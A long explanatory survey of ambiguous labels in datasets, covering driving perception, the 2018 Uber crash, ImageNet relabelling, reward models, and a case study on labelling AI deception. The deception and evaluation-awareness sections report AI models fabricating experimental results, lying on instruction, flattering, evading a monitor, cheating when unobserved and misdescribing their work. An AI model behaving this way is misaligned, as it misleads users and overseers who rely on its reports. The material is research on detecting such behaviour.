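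Renaming classes is not enough to reconcile datasets that divide objects differently. In the versions that Kennerley and colleagues used, Waymo has three classes, Cityscapes has eight and nuImages has 24. The nuImages class "police vehicle" includes both cars and motorcycles, which Cityscapes puts in separate classes. Instead of renaming classes, Kennerley and colleagues trained a model to convert labels. The model combined each dataset's original labels with predictions from models trained on the other datasets.

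Kennerley and colleagues then tested whether the converted labels helped a model detect objects by the Cityscapes rules. A model trained on about 3,000 Cityscapes images had an average precision of 55.2, a score out of 100 that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms. Adding images from the other datasets, with labels guessed by a Cityscapes model, raised the score to 56.9. Using the converted labels instead raised it to 59.6. Gains on Waymo and nuImages were smaller. The original labels were evidently useful once converted, but the researchers did not report a test with unconverted labels, so their results do not show how much the conflicting rules would have lowered the score.

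Users can't always find out which rule a dataset follows. *AutoExpert* (2025) notes that two driving datasets, nuScenes and PandaSet, have public guidelines, which define 18 and 25 classes respectively. But *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) quotes a complaint that "sometimes datasets lack information about how annotations were done". It also lists the absence of shared standards as one cause of inconsistent labels across organisations.

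### Removing ambiguous people from the training data

Schwirten and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer simply discards ambiguous cases. They used EuroCity Persons, a dataset for detecting pedestrians in street scenes, and scored each labelled object by how people would answer the question "Is this a human being?" If n annotators answer "yes", "no" or "can't tell" (marked "?"), the ambiguity α is

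$$\alpha=1-\gamma\cdot 2\left|\frac{n_{\text{yes}}}{n-n_?}-\frac12\right|,\qquad \gamma=1-\frac{n_?}{n}$$

and α is 1 if everyone answers "can't tell". The formula simplifies to

$$\alpha=1-\frac{|n_{\text{yes}}-n_{\text{no}}|}{n}$$

so ambiguity is high when neither answer has much of a lead. If seven of ten annotators say yes, one says no and two can't tell, α is 0.4. When nobody answers "can't tell", a score of 0.65 means a split of about 68 to 32, and a score of 0.5 means a split of 75 to 25.

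The dataset has only one final label per object, so Schwirten and colleagues used a model to estimate how annotators would have answered. They trained one pedestrian detector on all the data and another without the objects that scored 0.65 or more, then tested both on the full test set and on versions pruned at 0.65 and 0.5.

The detector trained on pruned data had higher precision, the share of objects marked as pedestrians that were pedestrians. Its recall, the share of actual pedestrians it found, was slightly lower, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was higher. It also did better on the benchmark's main measure, which weighs missed pedestrians against false alarms, except for people who were 40% to 80% hidden. Both detectors scored better on the pruned test sets, as expected, since pruning removes the hardest cases.

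The result on hidden people was weak because objects with high ambiguity scores were disproportionately people behind something, so pruning removed many of the examples from which a detector could learn to recognise them. A driving system needs to detect someone stepping out from behind a parked van, so the trade may be a poor one for safety. Schwirten and colleagues warn developers to check what they are removing.

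The experiment supports only part of the paper's argument. Schwirten and colleagues describe two sources of ambiguity, poor visibility and unclear class definitions, but their score barely measures the second. A clearly visible cyclist waiting with one foot down is obviously human, so the score would be close to zero even if annotators split evenly between "pedestrian" and "rider". The results therefore show what happens when a developer removes people who are hard to see. To test the effect of the class definition, the researchers would have had to ask annotators which class each person belonged to.

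Two of the four authors work for Quality Match, an annotation company with a commercial interest in showing that measuring ambiguity is useful. The method for estimating annotators' answers comes from a manuscript that one of them co-wrote.

### A pedestrian outside a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. The system could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the system did in the last seconds before the crash.

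| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the same two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

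The system detected Herzberg in good time but never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, this was because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design did not account for jaywalkers.

Each wrong classification led to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path. The system generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane and that "other" objects would stay where they were. Whenever the classification changed, the system also discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was walking across the road. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second, as its designers had intended, to avoid reacting to false alarms.

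Accounts differ on how strict the limitation was. Euronews (2019) quoted an NTSB document as stating that the system could not classify an object as a pedestrian "unless that object was near a crosswalk". The final report describes a softer restriction, in which the system did not assign a likely destination to pedestrians away from a crosswalk but might still predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It is therefore unclear how much the crosswalk assumption affected classification and how much it affected only the predictions.

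The system's design covered too few pedestrians, and none of the NTSB's findings concerns mislabelled data. An annotator who marks a person on foot as a vehicle has made a labelling error, which a colleague with the guideline can correct. But if the guideline defines pedestrians as people on foot near a crosswalk, an annotator who leaves out someone crossing elsewhere, as Herzberg was, has applied it correctly. Neither an agreement check nor test data labelled under the same definition would reveal the omission.

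The NTSB did not blame the boundary between pedestrian and rider for the crash, even though Herzberg was pushing a bicycle. The crash still shows why that boundary matters, because a system that expects cyclists to follow their lane will make the wrong prediction about a person wheeling a bicycle across it.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes and, according to Euronews, to recognise jaywalkers. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, when Uber ran the newer version on the sensor data from the crash, the software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. The new version contained other changes, so the test does not show how much the wider category contributed.

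The category was only one of several causes. The safety operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and was looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber's safety culture and the company's decision to switch off Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it. In a Volvo simulation that assumed ideal sensors, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

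### Photographs that fit several ImageNet labels

ImageNet, long the standard test for image classifiers, gives each photograph one of 1,000 labels. Its creators searched the web for each class and asked crowd workers whether the photographs contained that object. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that the workers did not know what the other classes were. A photograph could therefore keep the label from its search even if another label fitted better.

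Tsipras and colleagues collected new labels for 10,000 photographs and found that 2,156 contained objects from more than one class. In 650 of these, most annotators thought the main object was not the one in the ImageNet label.

In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) re-examined the 50,000 ImageNet photographs that researchers use to test models. They kept the original label wherever a set of models all agreed with it, and had people check the other 24,889 photographs. About 29% of the photographs they relabelled contained several objects or belonged to classes that were effectively duplicates. The final set had 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs. They discarded the other 3,163 because no label survived for them.

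Some of the original labels were errors, such as a school bus labelled "passenger car". An image of a desk with a computer, a monitor and a keyboard poses a different problem, because all three labels are correct and the task has no rule for choosing one. The classes "sunglass" and "sunglasses" pose a third problem, because even a careful annotator could not tell them apart.

Models learned to predict which of several correct labels ImageNet would use. For photographs labelled "desktop computer", a model that picked at random among the correct labels would match ImageNet's label about 30% of the time. Two leading models matched it 71% of the time. Beyer and colleagues conclude that a significant part of the apparent progress on ImageNet came from exploiting such patterns in the labelling process.

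Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators label the same 50,000 photographs from scratch. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the photographs fitted several labels, and 3.8% contained nothing from the 1,000 classes. In the version by Beyer and colleagues, they counted only 14.9% of photographs with several labels.

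Much of the difference comes from the instructions. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every object they could find, including some only a few dozen pixels wide. Because the labels depended on how hard each person looked, the team changed the rule to cover only objects that stand out at first sight. The share of photographs that "fit several labels" therefore depends partly on the guideline.

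The team had expected to be able to write reliable guidelines in advance from earlier research on ImageNet's flaws, but annotators kept raising new questions, such as whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face. The team revised class definitions during the work and added attributes for imitations and reflections. Like the "pushing" attribute in DrivIng, these let later users draw the boundary where they need it. Volkov and colleagues also acknowledge that if a definition in their shared table is wrong, the error spreads to every photograph of that class.

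The new labels raised some models' scores more than others. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02, which had trained on ImageNet labels, rose only from 91.3% to 91.4%. The new scoring accepts any correct label, which should help every model. EVA-02 probably gained so little because it had already learned which of the correct labels ImageNet used, and the old scoring had rewarded it for that.

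## Case study: deciding what counts as deception by an AI system

The label "deceptive" is harder to check than a label on a photograph, which annotators can look at again if they disagree. Whether a statement is deceptive depends on what the speaker believed and intended and on what the listener came to believe, and a transcript records none of these. Developers still need the label to report how honest their models are, and some researchers need it to build detectors meant to raise an alarm when a model deceives someone.

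Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.1, describes a typical case. In a coding session where it could not run code, an early version of the model wrote two strategies for a game's computer opponent and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". An annotator can see that the statement is false but cannot tell whether the model had lost track of what it had done or was making up a result.

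Anthropic looked for the answer in the model's internal activity, using a tool that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model turns this activity, a long list of numbers, into a written description. A second model turns the description back into numbers, and training rewards the pair for recovering the original list. For the words about the test runs, the tool described a model "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". This suggests that the model knew its claim was false. However, training does not directly reward the descriptions for being faithful, and most annotators have only the transcript.

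### What the definitions require

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Under this definition, the system must affect what listeners believe and must be pursuing something, but it need not have beliefs itself. Because the inducement must be systematic, a single transcript is not enough to apply the definition.

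Ward and colleagues (2023) define deception as intentionally causing a listener to hold a false belief that the speaker does not share. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) describes how to test for the intention in a simple game. One player is either strong or weak, and defends even when weak so that the other player will not attack. If the other player were certain not to attack, the first player would be willing to play honestly and retreat when weak, so preventing the attack was the reason for the bluff. The test uses only behaviour, but this includes how the player would behave in a situation that did not occur.

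*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on "strategic" deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. The paper excludes errors, as well as statements that a model knows to be false but makes without meaning to deceive.

Some researchers avoid having to judge a model's intentions by studying lies, which they define as statements the model believes to be false. Smith and colleagues discuss this as a possible workaround.

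### Five answers about a used car

The definitions are easier to compare on hypothetical cases. A chatbot on a car dealer's website answers questions about a car that has been in a collision.

- **Error:** The dealer's records omit the collision, and the chatbot tells a buyer that the car has never been in one.
- **Lie on instruction:** The records mention the collision, but the dealer has instructed the chatbot to deny it to every buyer, and it does.
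- **Role-play:** A user asks the chatbot to play a crooked salesman in a comedy sketch. In character, it swears that the car has never had a scratch.
- **True but misleading answer:** Nobody has told the chatbot to hide the collision, but whenever buyers ask about accidents it replies, "It passed its safety inspection last month." This is true.
- **Flattery:** The chatbot congratulates buyers on the price they have agreed, although it calls the same price poor when a neutral user asks.

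The table assumes that buyers believe what the chatbot tells them and that the user in the role-play knows it is a sketch.

| Case | Systematic false beliefs (Park) | Intended false belief (Ward) | Strategic deception (Smith) | Known falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | No | No | No | No |
| Lie on instruction | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Role-play | No | No | No | Disputed |
| True but misleading answer | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |
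| Flattery | Yes | Unclear | Out of scope | Yes |

Only the error gets the same label throughout, and an annotator who did not know what was in the dealer's records could not tell the error from the lie.

When a chatbot lies to a car buyer on instruction, it is unclear whether this is deception under Ward and colleagues' definition, because the chatbot may not care what the buyer believes. If the buyer were certain to think the car undamaged anyway, a chatbot that wanted to mislead would have no reason to lie, but one that was only following instructions would still do so. A later survey, *AI Deception* (2025), uses a definition that covers systems that induce false beliefs "to secure self-beneficial outcomes". The dealer benefits from this lie, but the chatbot does only if obeying an instruction counts as a benefit.

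This row of the table affects published honesty scores. Anthropic tests its models on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Mythos 5.1 scored lower than other recent Claude models because it was more willing to write false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked, when instructed to. Its reasoning showed that it recognised the claims as false but considered them low in harm. The lower score shows that the model tells more known falsehoods, but not that it tries harder to mislead anyone.

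Some of the disagreements in the table come from an underspecified definition. For example, a developer can settle whether flattery counts as deception by adding a sentence to the guideline. The cells marked "unclear" are closer to item ambiguity, since the annotator would need to know why the chatbot answered as it did. Smith and colleagues suspect that for current models, that question may sometimes have no definite answer. If so, those items would be absolute borderline cases, which no further information can settle.

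### Examples that may not show deception

To test a deception detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that no such examples of strategic deception exist yet, and give three reasons.

Behaviour can mislead without any plan to mislead. A stick insect's shape fools predators. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or may only have learned that whining opens the door. A poker player bluffs based on what they expect the opponent to believe. Smith and colleagues want detectors for the poker player's kind of deception, but a transcript may not be enough to tell it apart from the dog's behaviour.

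Smith and colleagues' most realistic example is a model that another research team trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language, which the monitor missed. It may have worked out how to get past the monitor, or acquired a habit of describing some nationalities harshly. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training task was so narrow, but they say that further investigation is needed to be sure.

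The second reason is role-play. In one MASK scenario, the model's instructions cast it as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House after a security incident, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, and added stage directions about its posture and steady voice. MASK would count the answer as dishonest, but it reads like a thriller scene written for someone who knows it is fiction.

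Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see instructions like those in the MASK prompts in real use. All but one found most groups of these prompts much less plausible than a control set from real users. When asked to guess the prompt writer's job, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often named an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that these questions may have prompted the models to consider whether the scenarios were real, so the answers do not prove that the models had already noticed the scenarios were artificial.

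An instruction can also produce a false answer that only looks like a lie. In an early version of another dataset, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that a correct answer will help them build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter in reply. A wrong letter looks like deliberate deception if the model knew the answer, but Gemma 3 27B often gave one and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues think it was probably trying to compromise between refusing and following the format, though they allow that it may have been trying to deceive the user and failed to hide it.

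The third reason is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Researchers often establish a belief in one conversation and count a contradictory statement in another as a lie. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, it kept claiming to be Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. It did not persist when the prompt was "Pretend you are Qwen", and on MASK a request to stop role-playing nearly always brought back its real identity. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed the model's belief. Its claim to be Qwen would then be an honest error, although a researcher comparing it with a belief established in another conversation would label it a lie. The flattery case has the same problem, since the chatbot's view of the price might change with the buyer's mood.

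Observers can usually guess an animal's motive, such as food or safety, and infer its beliefs from its actions, but a language model's motives and beliefs are both uncertain. A chatbot also does little except talk, so researchers can seldom catch it doing something that contradicts what it says. Smith and colleagues therefore see more promise in studying agents, which edit files and run programs.

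Researchers can also label transcripts using the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model writes that it will mislead the user, there is little doubt about the label. But if researchers label every other transcript honest, the honest examples will include deception that the model didn't mention in its reasoning, and a detector that only recognises talk of deceiving will get a high score.

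These arguments are strongest against treating each transcript as proof of strategic deception. The new experiments use only a few models, all from Google, where the three researchers work. Other models may interpret the same prompts differently. A detector trained on doubtful examples might still work on clear ones. Smith and colleagues accept this but point out that nobody can confirm it without clear examples to test on.

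### Detectors trained on one kind of lie

The most common detector is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and labels it honest or deceptive. Researchers often train probes on instructed lies because these are easy to produce. If a probe learns to recognise known falsehoods, it will miss the chatbot's true answer about the safety inspection and may flag the comedy sketch. If it learns only to recognise an instruction to lie, it will also miss flattery.

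Smith and colleagues suggest that a falsehood detector could also catch strategic deception, because a deceiver must be able to state falsehoods knowingly. The chatbot's answer about the inspection is a counterexample, since it misleads without saying anything false. Their proposal to ask follow-up questions might help, because if the buyer asks directly about a collision, the chatbot must admit it, lie or evade the question again.

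In published tests, probes transferred well between some kinds of falsehood and badly between others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained a probe on each of five types of truth, and each probe worked on the other four types. Neither these probes nor earlier ones detected flattering lies or "expectation-inverted" lies, whose name suggests that the listener expects a falsehood. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies had an ROC AUC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary types, well below the chance level of 0.5, so a developer who relied on it would mostly investigate honest answers.

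A probe trained on all the kinds of deception together did well on all of them. This is encouraging for a developer who can list the kinds in advance, but the developer has to decide which ones belong on the list.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also found that probes transferred better between flattery and ordinary falsehood in base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chatbots. That later training seems to separate the two. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) argues instead that flattery and lying share internal machinery, though its results suggest that the overlap is partial. Removing the internal direction associated with lying from Mistral-7B reduced flattery by 14%. Removing the direction associated with flattery did not reduce the paper's measure of lying in the original model, but reduced it by 18% after the model had been trained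 to flatter less.

The same paper tested whether probes trained on flattery could detect lies, but its labels make the test hard to interpret. Examples were labeled "flattery" when the user was wrong and "lying" when a statement was false. A probe that detected only false claims could therefore pass the test without detecting deception.

A probe can achieve a perfect score by detecting differences between prompts rather than lies. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about one subject, such as history, identified lies about other subjects with a score of 1.0. But every lie came from a prompt that began with an invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the game. Answers in such a game might not be deceptive under the definitions of Park and Ward.

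Scores can also vary when each probe is matched to its own kind of lie. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used models trained to lie in specific ways, each with its own probe. The score was 0.913 for a model that invented citations but only 0.626 for one that deliberately did badly at maths. Changing the preceding turn of the conversation raised the scores to 0.988 and 0.927. An average score for "deception" would therefore depend heavily on which lies the researchers chose to include. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) starts from this variety and uses separate training prompts for 16 types of deception, including white lies, evasion and partial truths.

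### "Evaluation awareness" in a system card

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Developers therefore try to measure "evaluation awareness", another label for an internal state. For Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge model scored the transcript from 1 to 10. The judge's definition required the model to regard its situation as a test, whether or not it said so, and required this to "shape a substantive choice". A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readouts connected the awareness to something the model did. Mythos 5.2 reached this score on 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

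cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the confusing wording and incomplete results leave it unclear how common the awareness is. The post also complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

The first objection is sound, because the definition combines two separate questions: whether the model recognises a test and whether it acts on that recognition. Suppose one model recognises a test in 80 of 100 transcripts and acts on it in 43, while another recognises a test in 43 and acts on it every time. Both would score 43%. Scores from 2 to 5 do not distinguish the two models either, since that range covers both weak evidence of awareness and awareness with no link to the model's actions.

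The word "shape" also implies causation, which a single transcript can't establish. In an audit of Mythos 5.1, the model spent many simulated months supporting a lonely user and kept steering them towards friends and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned a test, but the readouts described the conversation as a "reward-model scoring example". A judge could connect that readout to the good advice, but the model might have given the same advice to a real user. Only rerunning the conversation so that it seemed more real, or more like a test, could show whether it would.

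The earlier system card defined verbalized awareness more loosely, as "speculation that the model may be in a testing or evaluation environment". This definition includes passing remarks that change nothing and excludes unspoken awareness, so its results are not comparable with the 43%. OpenAI found another unclear boundary in a model's reasoning about how its answers would be scored. The model mentioned both "the evaluation" and "the training environment", so it was unclear whether this was evaluation awareness or an attempt to game training.

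### When a rough definition is enough

A researcher can reply that useful work can begin before any of this is settled. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, state that they use "aware" loosely, for what a model's responses suggest, and then study how this apparent awareness affects its behaviour. Smith and colleagues also see promise in varying how obvious a test is and measuring whether the model behaves differently.

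peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. The task was one that tempts models to cheat. One added line, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut the share of runs with cheating from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1 the share hardly moved, from 57% to 53%. This gives the size and direction of an effect without any ruling on what the model was aware of. It comes from a single task and a few days' work, and the line may have worked partly as a hint that cheating was unwelcome.

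A rough definition is enough when the decision depends on the behaviour and annotators can see that behaviour. Anthropic, for example, gave its models coding tasks in which the solution had been left in the files, and counted how often they used it without telling the user. Mythos 5.1 did so 70.1% of the time. A developer who wants models to disclose their sources can act on that figure whether or not the silence counts as deception. The same reasoning supports comparing 43% with 35% if the judge and the test scenarios stayed the same, but it does not support reading 43% as the share of tests that the model noticed.

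Even visible behaviour needs checking against something other than the model's account of it. At first, peralice thought some of the cheating labels were grading errors because Fable 5.2 had described its solutions as legitimate, but the code contained different numbers from the ones the model had described.

The rough approach fails when a model adapts to the measurement. Smith and colleagues leave flattery out of their definition because developers can measure it from behaviour and train it away. A model that deceives strategically might deliberately pass the same behavioural test and act differently afterwards, so for that risk a developer has to ask what the model believes and wants.

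## Preference data and reward models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train chatbots to score highly on a reward model, which learns from annotators' comparisons of answers. If the guideline asks annotators to choose the more "helpful" answer without defining the word, the reward model learns a mixture of their interpretations.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, and converts the difference into the probability that an annotator prefers A:

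$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 means 73%, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. One answer is a full guide and the other is two sentences long. If 60% of annotators read "helpful" as thorough, they choose the guide, while the 40% who read it as brief choose the short answer. The best fit sets the probability at 0.6, which makes the difference in scores

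$$r_{\text{guide}}-r_{\text{short}}=\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}\approx 0.41$$

Now suppose that all the annotators read "helpful" as thorough but carelessly pick the wrong answer 40% of the time. The guide again wins 60% of comparisons, and the difference is again 0.41. The reward model is trained only on the choices, so it learns the same difference whether annotators disagree about what "helpful" means or agree but often make mistakes.

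The developer needs to know whether a choice reflects an annotator's fixed reading or carelessness, because a new rule would settle only the first case. Records of who made each choice would help. Over twenty similar pairs, an annotator with a fixed reading would choose the longer answer nearly every time or almost never, while a careless one would choose it about twelve times. Standard training, however, pools the choices without the annotators' names.

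Taking a majority vote before training hides the split further. With 25 annotators per pair, the guide wins 85% of the majority votes and the difference grows to 1.70, even if the developer wanted short answers.

### Hidden differences between annotators

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. This includes who the annotator is and which standard they applied. The paper mentions annotators who interpret the instructions differently.

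They prove that Bradley–Terry training on such data ranks answers by their Borda count. In an election, this voting rule gives a candidate one point for each rival that a voter ranks lower. For a set of n answers, the Borda count of answer a is its average probability of winning a comparison:

$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b}p(a,b)$$

Here p(a,b) is the share of annotators who prefer a to b, and p(a,a) is one half. The proof uses the fact that the best-fitting scores give each answer as many predicted wins as it actually had. An answer with more wins overall must therefore have a higher score.

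Hidden differences do no harm if they affect every answer in the same way, as random slips of judgement might. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the reward model then ranks answers by their average value to annotators. The ranking can be wrong when a hidden difference matters more for some answers than for others.

One of their proofs contains a small case, which also fits the carpet question. Three groups of annotators put different values on three answers.

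| | Full guide | Short paragraph | One sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of annotators | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% of annotators | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% of annotators | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Fitted Bradley–Terry score | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 |

The full guide has the highest average value and beats each of the other answers by 60 to 40, but the short paragraph gets the top score because it beats the single sentence by 90 to 10. The fitted scores imply that 54% of annotators prefer the paragraph to the guide, when only 40% do. Without the single sentence in the data, the guide would come first, so the order of two answers can depend on which third answer is included.

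The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and scores that can take any value. Preference datasets often contain only two answers to a prompt, so a reversal this neat may be rare in practice. But Siththaranjan and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with options on a scale from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their position on the scale, and those from 0.8 upwards were worth either double their position or nothing, with equal probability. The top options were still the best on average, but their Borda counts were far lower than those of options just under 0.8, and the learned scores followed the Borda counts.

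Comparisons do not record how strongly an annotator prefers one response to another, so a better method of fitting the scores would not solve the problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average values from comparisons alone. They give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and mildly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The few who need the grant would benefit greatly from reading about it, but each of their choices counts the same as anyone else's.

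They also tested reward models on real text. The training data came from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Combining the two sets resembles using a guideline that asks for the "better" answer and leaves annotators to choose the standard. They trained one reward model on each set and one on both. They then showed each model 187 pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help.

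| Standard in the training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Matched human choices on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model scored the harmful reply higher in a quarter of the pairs, although half of its training labels penalised harm. The experiment exaggerates what would happen with the original dataset, where most harmful requests were in the harmlessness half and reward models could use the prompt to predict which standard applied. The researchers removed this clue by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. The original data suggest that mixed standards do less damage when the prompt shows which one applies, but nothing in the carpet question shows whether an annotator wanted a long answer.

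### What people disagree about when they compare answers

Public preference datasets usually contain one label per pair, which hides any disagreement between annotators. For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual annotators' labels for two of these datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored both answers in each pair from 1 to 5.

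The researchers called a pair disputed if annotators preferred different answers, unless all the preferences were slight. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were disputed, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
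|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": describe one or act as one? | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste | Two recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How technical to be about Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
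| Safety | Whether to describe ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Two answers that recommend different wrong algorithms | 14% | 24% |

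Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotator mistakes. Mistakes do seem to account for fewer of the disagreements, although three of the researchers agreed only moderately when they sorted the same pairs (kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2).

The evidence that the rest is due to individual preference is weaker. "Underspecified task" refers to the user's request, not to the annotators' guideline. This is a type of item ambiguity, because only the user knows whether they wanted a description of a database server or an imitation of one. The scheme has no category for a gap in the guideline, so its effects would be counted under length, format or refusals.

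Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, and a developer could write a rule for it, such as "If both answers contain what the user needs, choose the shorter one." Annotators who favour long answers might then choose differently without changing their taste. A rule about when to refuse could work the same way, but a useful rule for choosing between two comic poems is harder to imagine. The 20% and 22% cover only unclear requests, so the share that a better guideline could settle may be considerably larger.

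### How reward models score disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues then trained Bradley–Terry reward models on each dataset, using either the majority's choice for each pair or every annotator's label. Ideally, a reward model would give similar scores to two answers that people disagree about. The table shows the average probability that the models assigned to the answer they scored higher.

| Type of test pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
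|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree on the winner | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most annotators call a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Disputed | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Strongly disputed | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

A pair is strongly disputed if at least one annotator considered the first answer significantly better and at least one considered the second significantly better. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was as confident about disputed pairs as about agreed ones. It was slightly more confident about strongly disputed pairs, but there were only 74 of them, so the difference may be due to chance. On HelpSteer2, the models were a little less confident about disputed pairs than about agreed ones.

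Majority voting explains part of this result, because it removes the split before training. Keeping every label made the MultiPref model less confident overall, but disputed pairs still scored almost the same as agreed pairs, at 0.663 and 0.669. The formula can represent a 60/40 split, as the carpet example shows. But to predict such a split for a new pair, the model has to detect from the text that people will disagree, and these models mostly failed to do that.

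A developer therefore can't find disputed pairs by looking for close scores. Zhang and colleagues tried this with their Bradley–Terry models and got ROC AUCs between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Two larger published reward models, tested on MultiPref, scored 0.49 and 0.40. Some newer designs, such as the one in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), predict a spread of scores for each answer so that a wide spread can serve as a warning.

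Language models that act as judges similarly often pick a winner even when annotators disagree. One that was allowed to declare a tie picked a winner in 73.8% of the disputed MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of the agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner in 57.3% of the disputed pairs and 64.6% of the agreed ones.

### Consistent annotators who answer different questions

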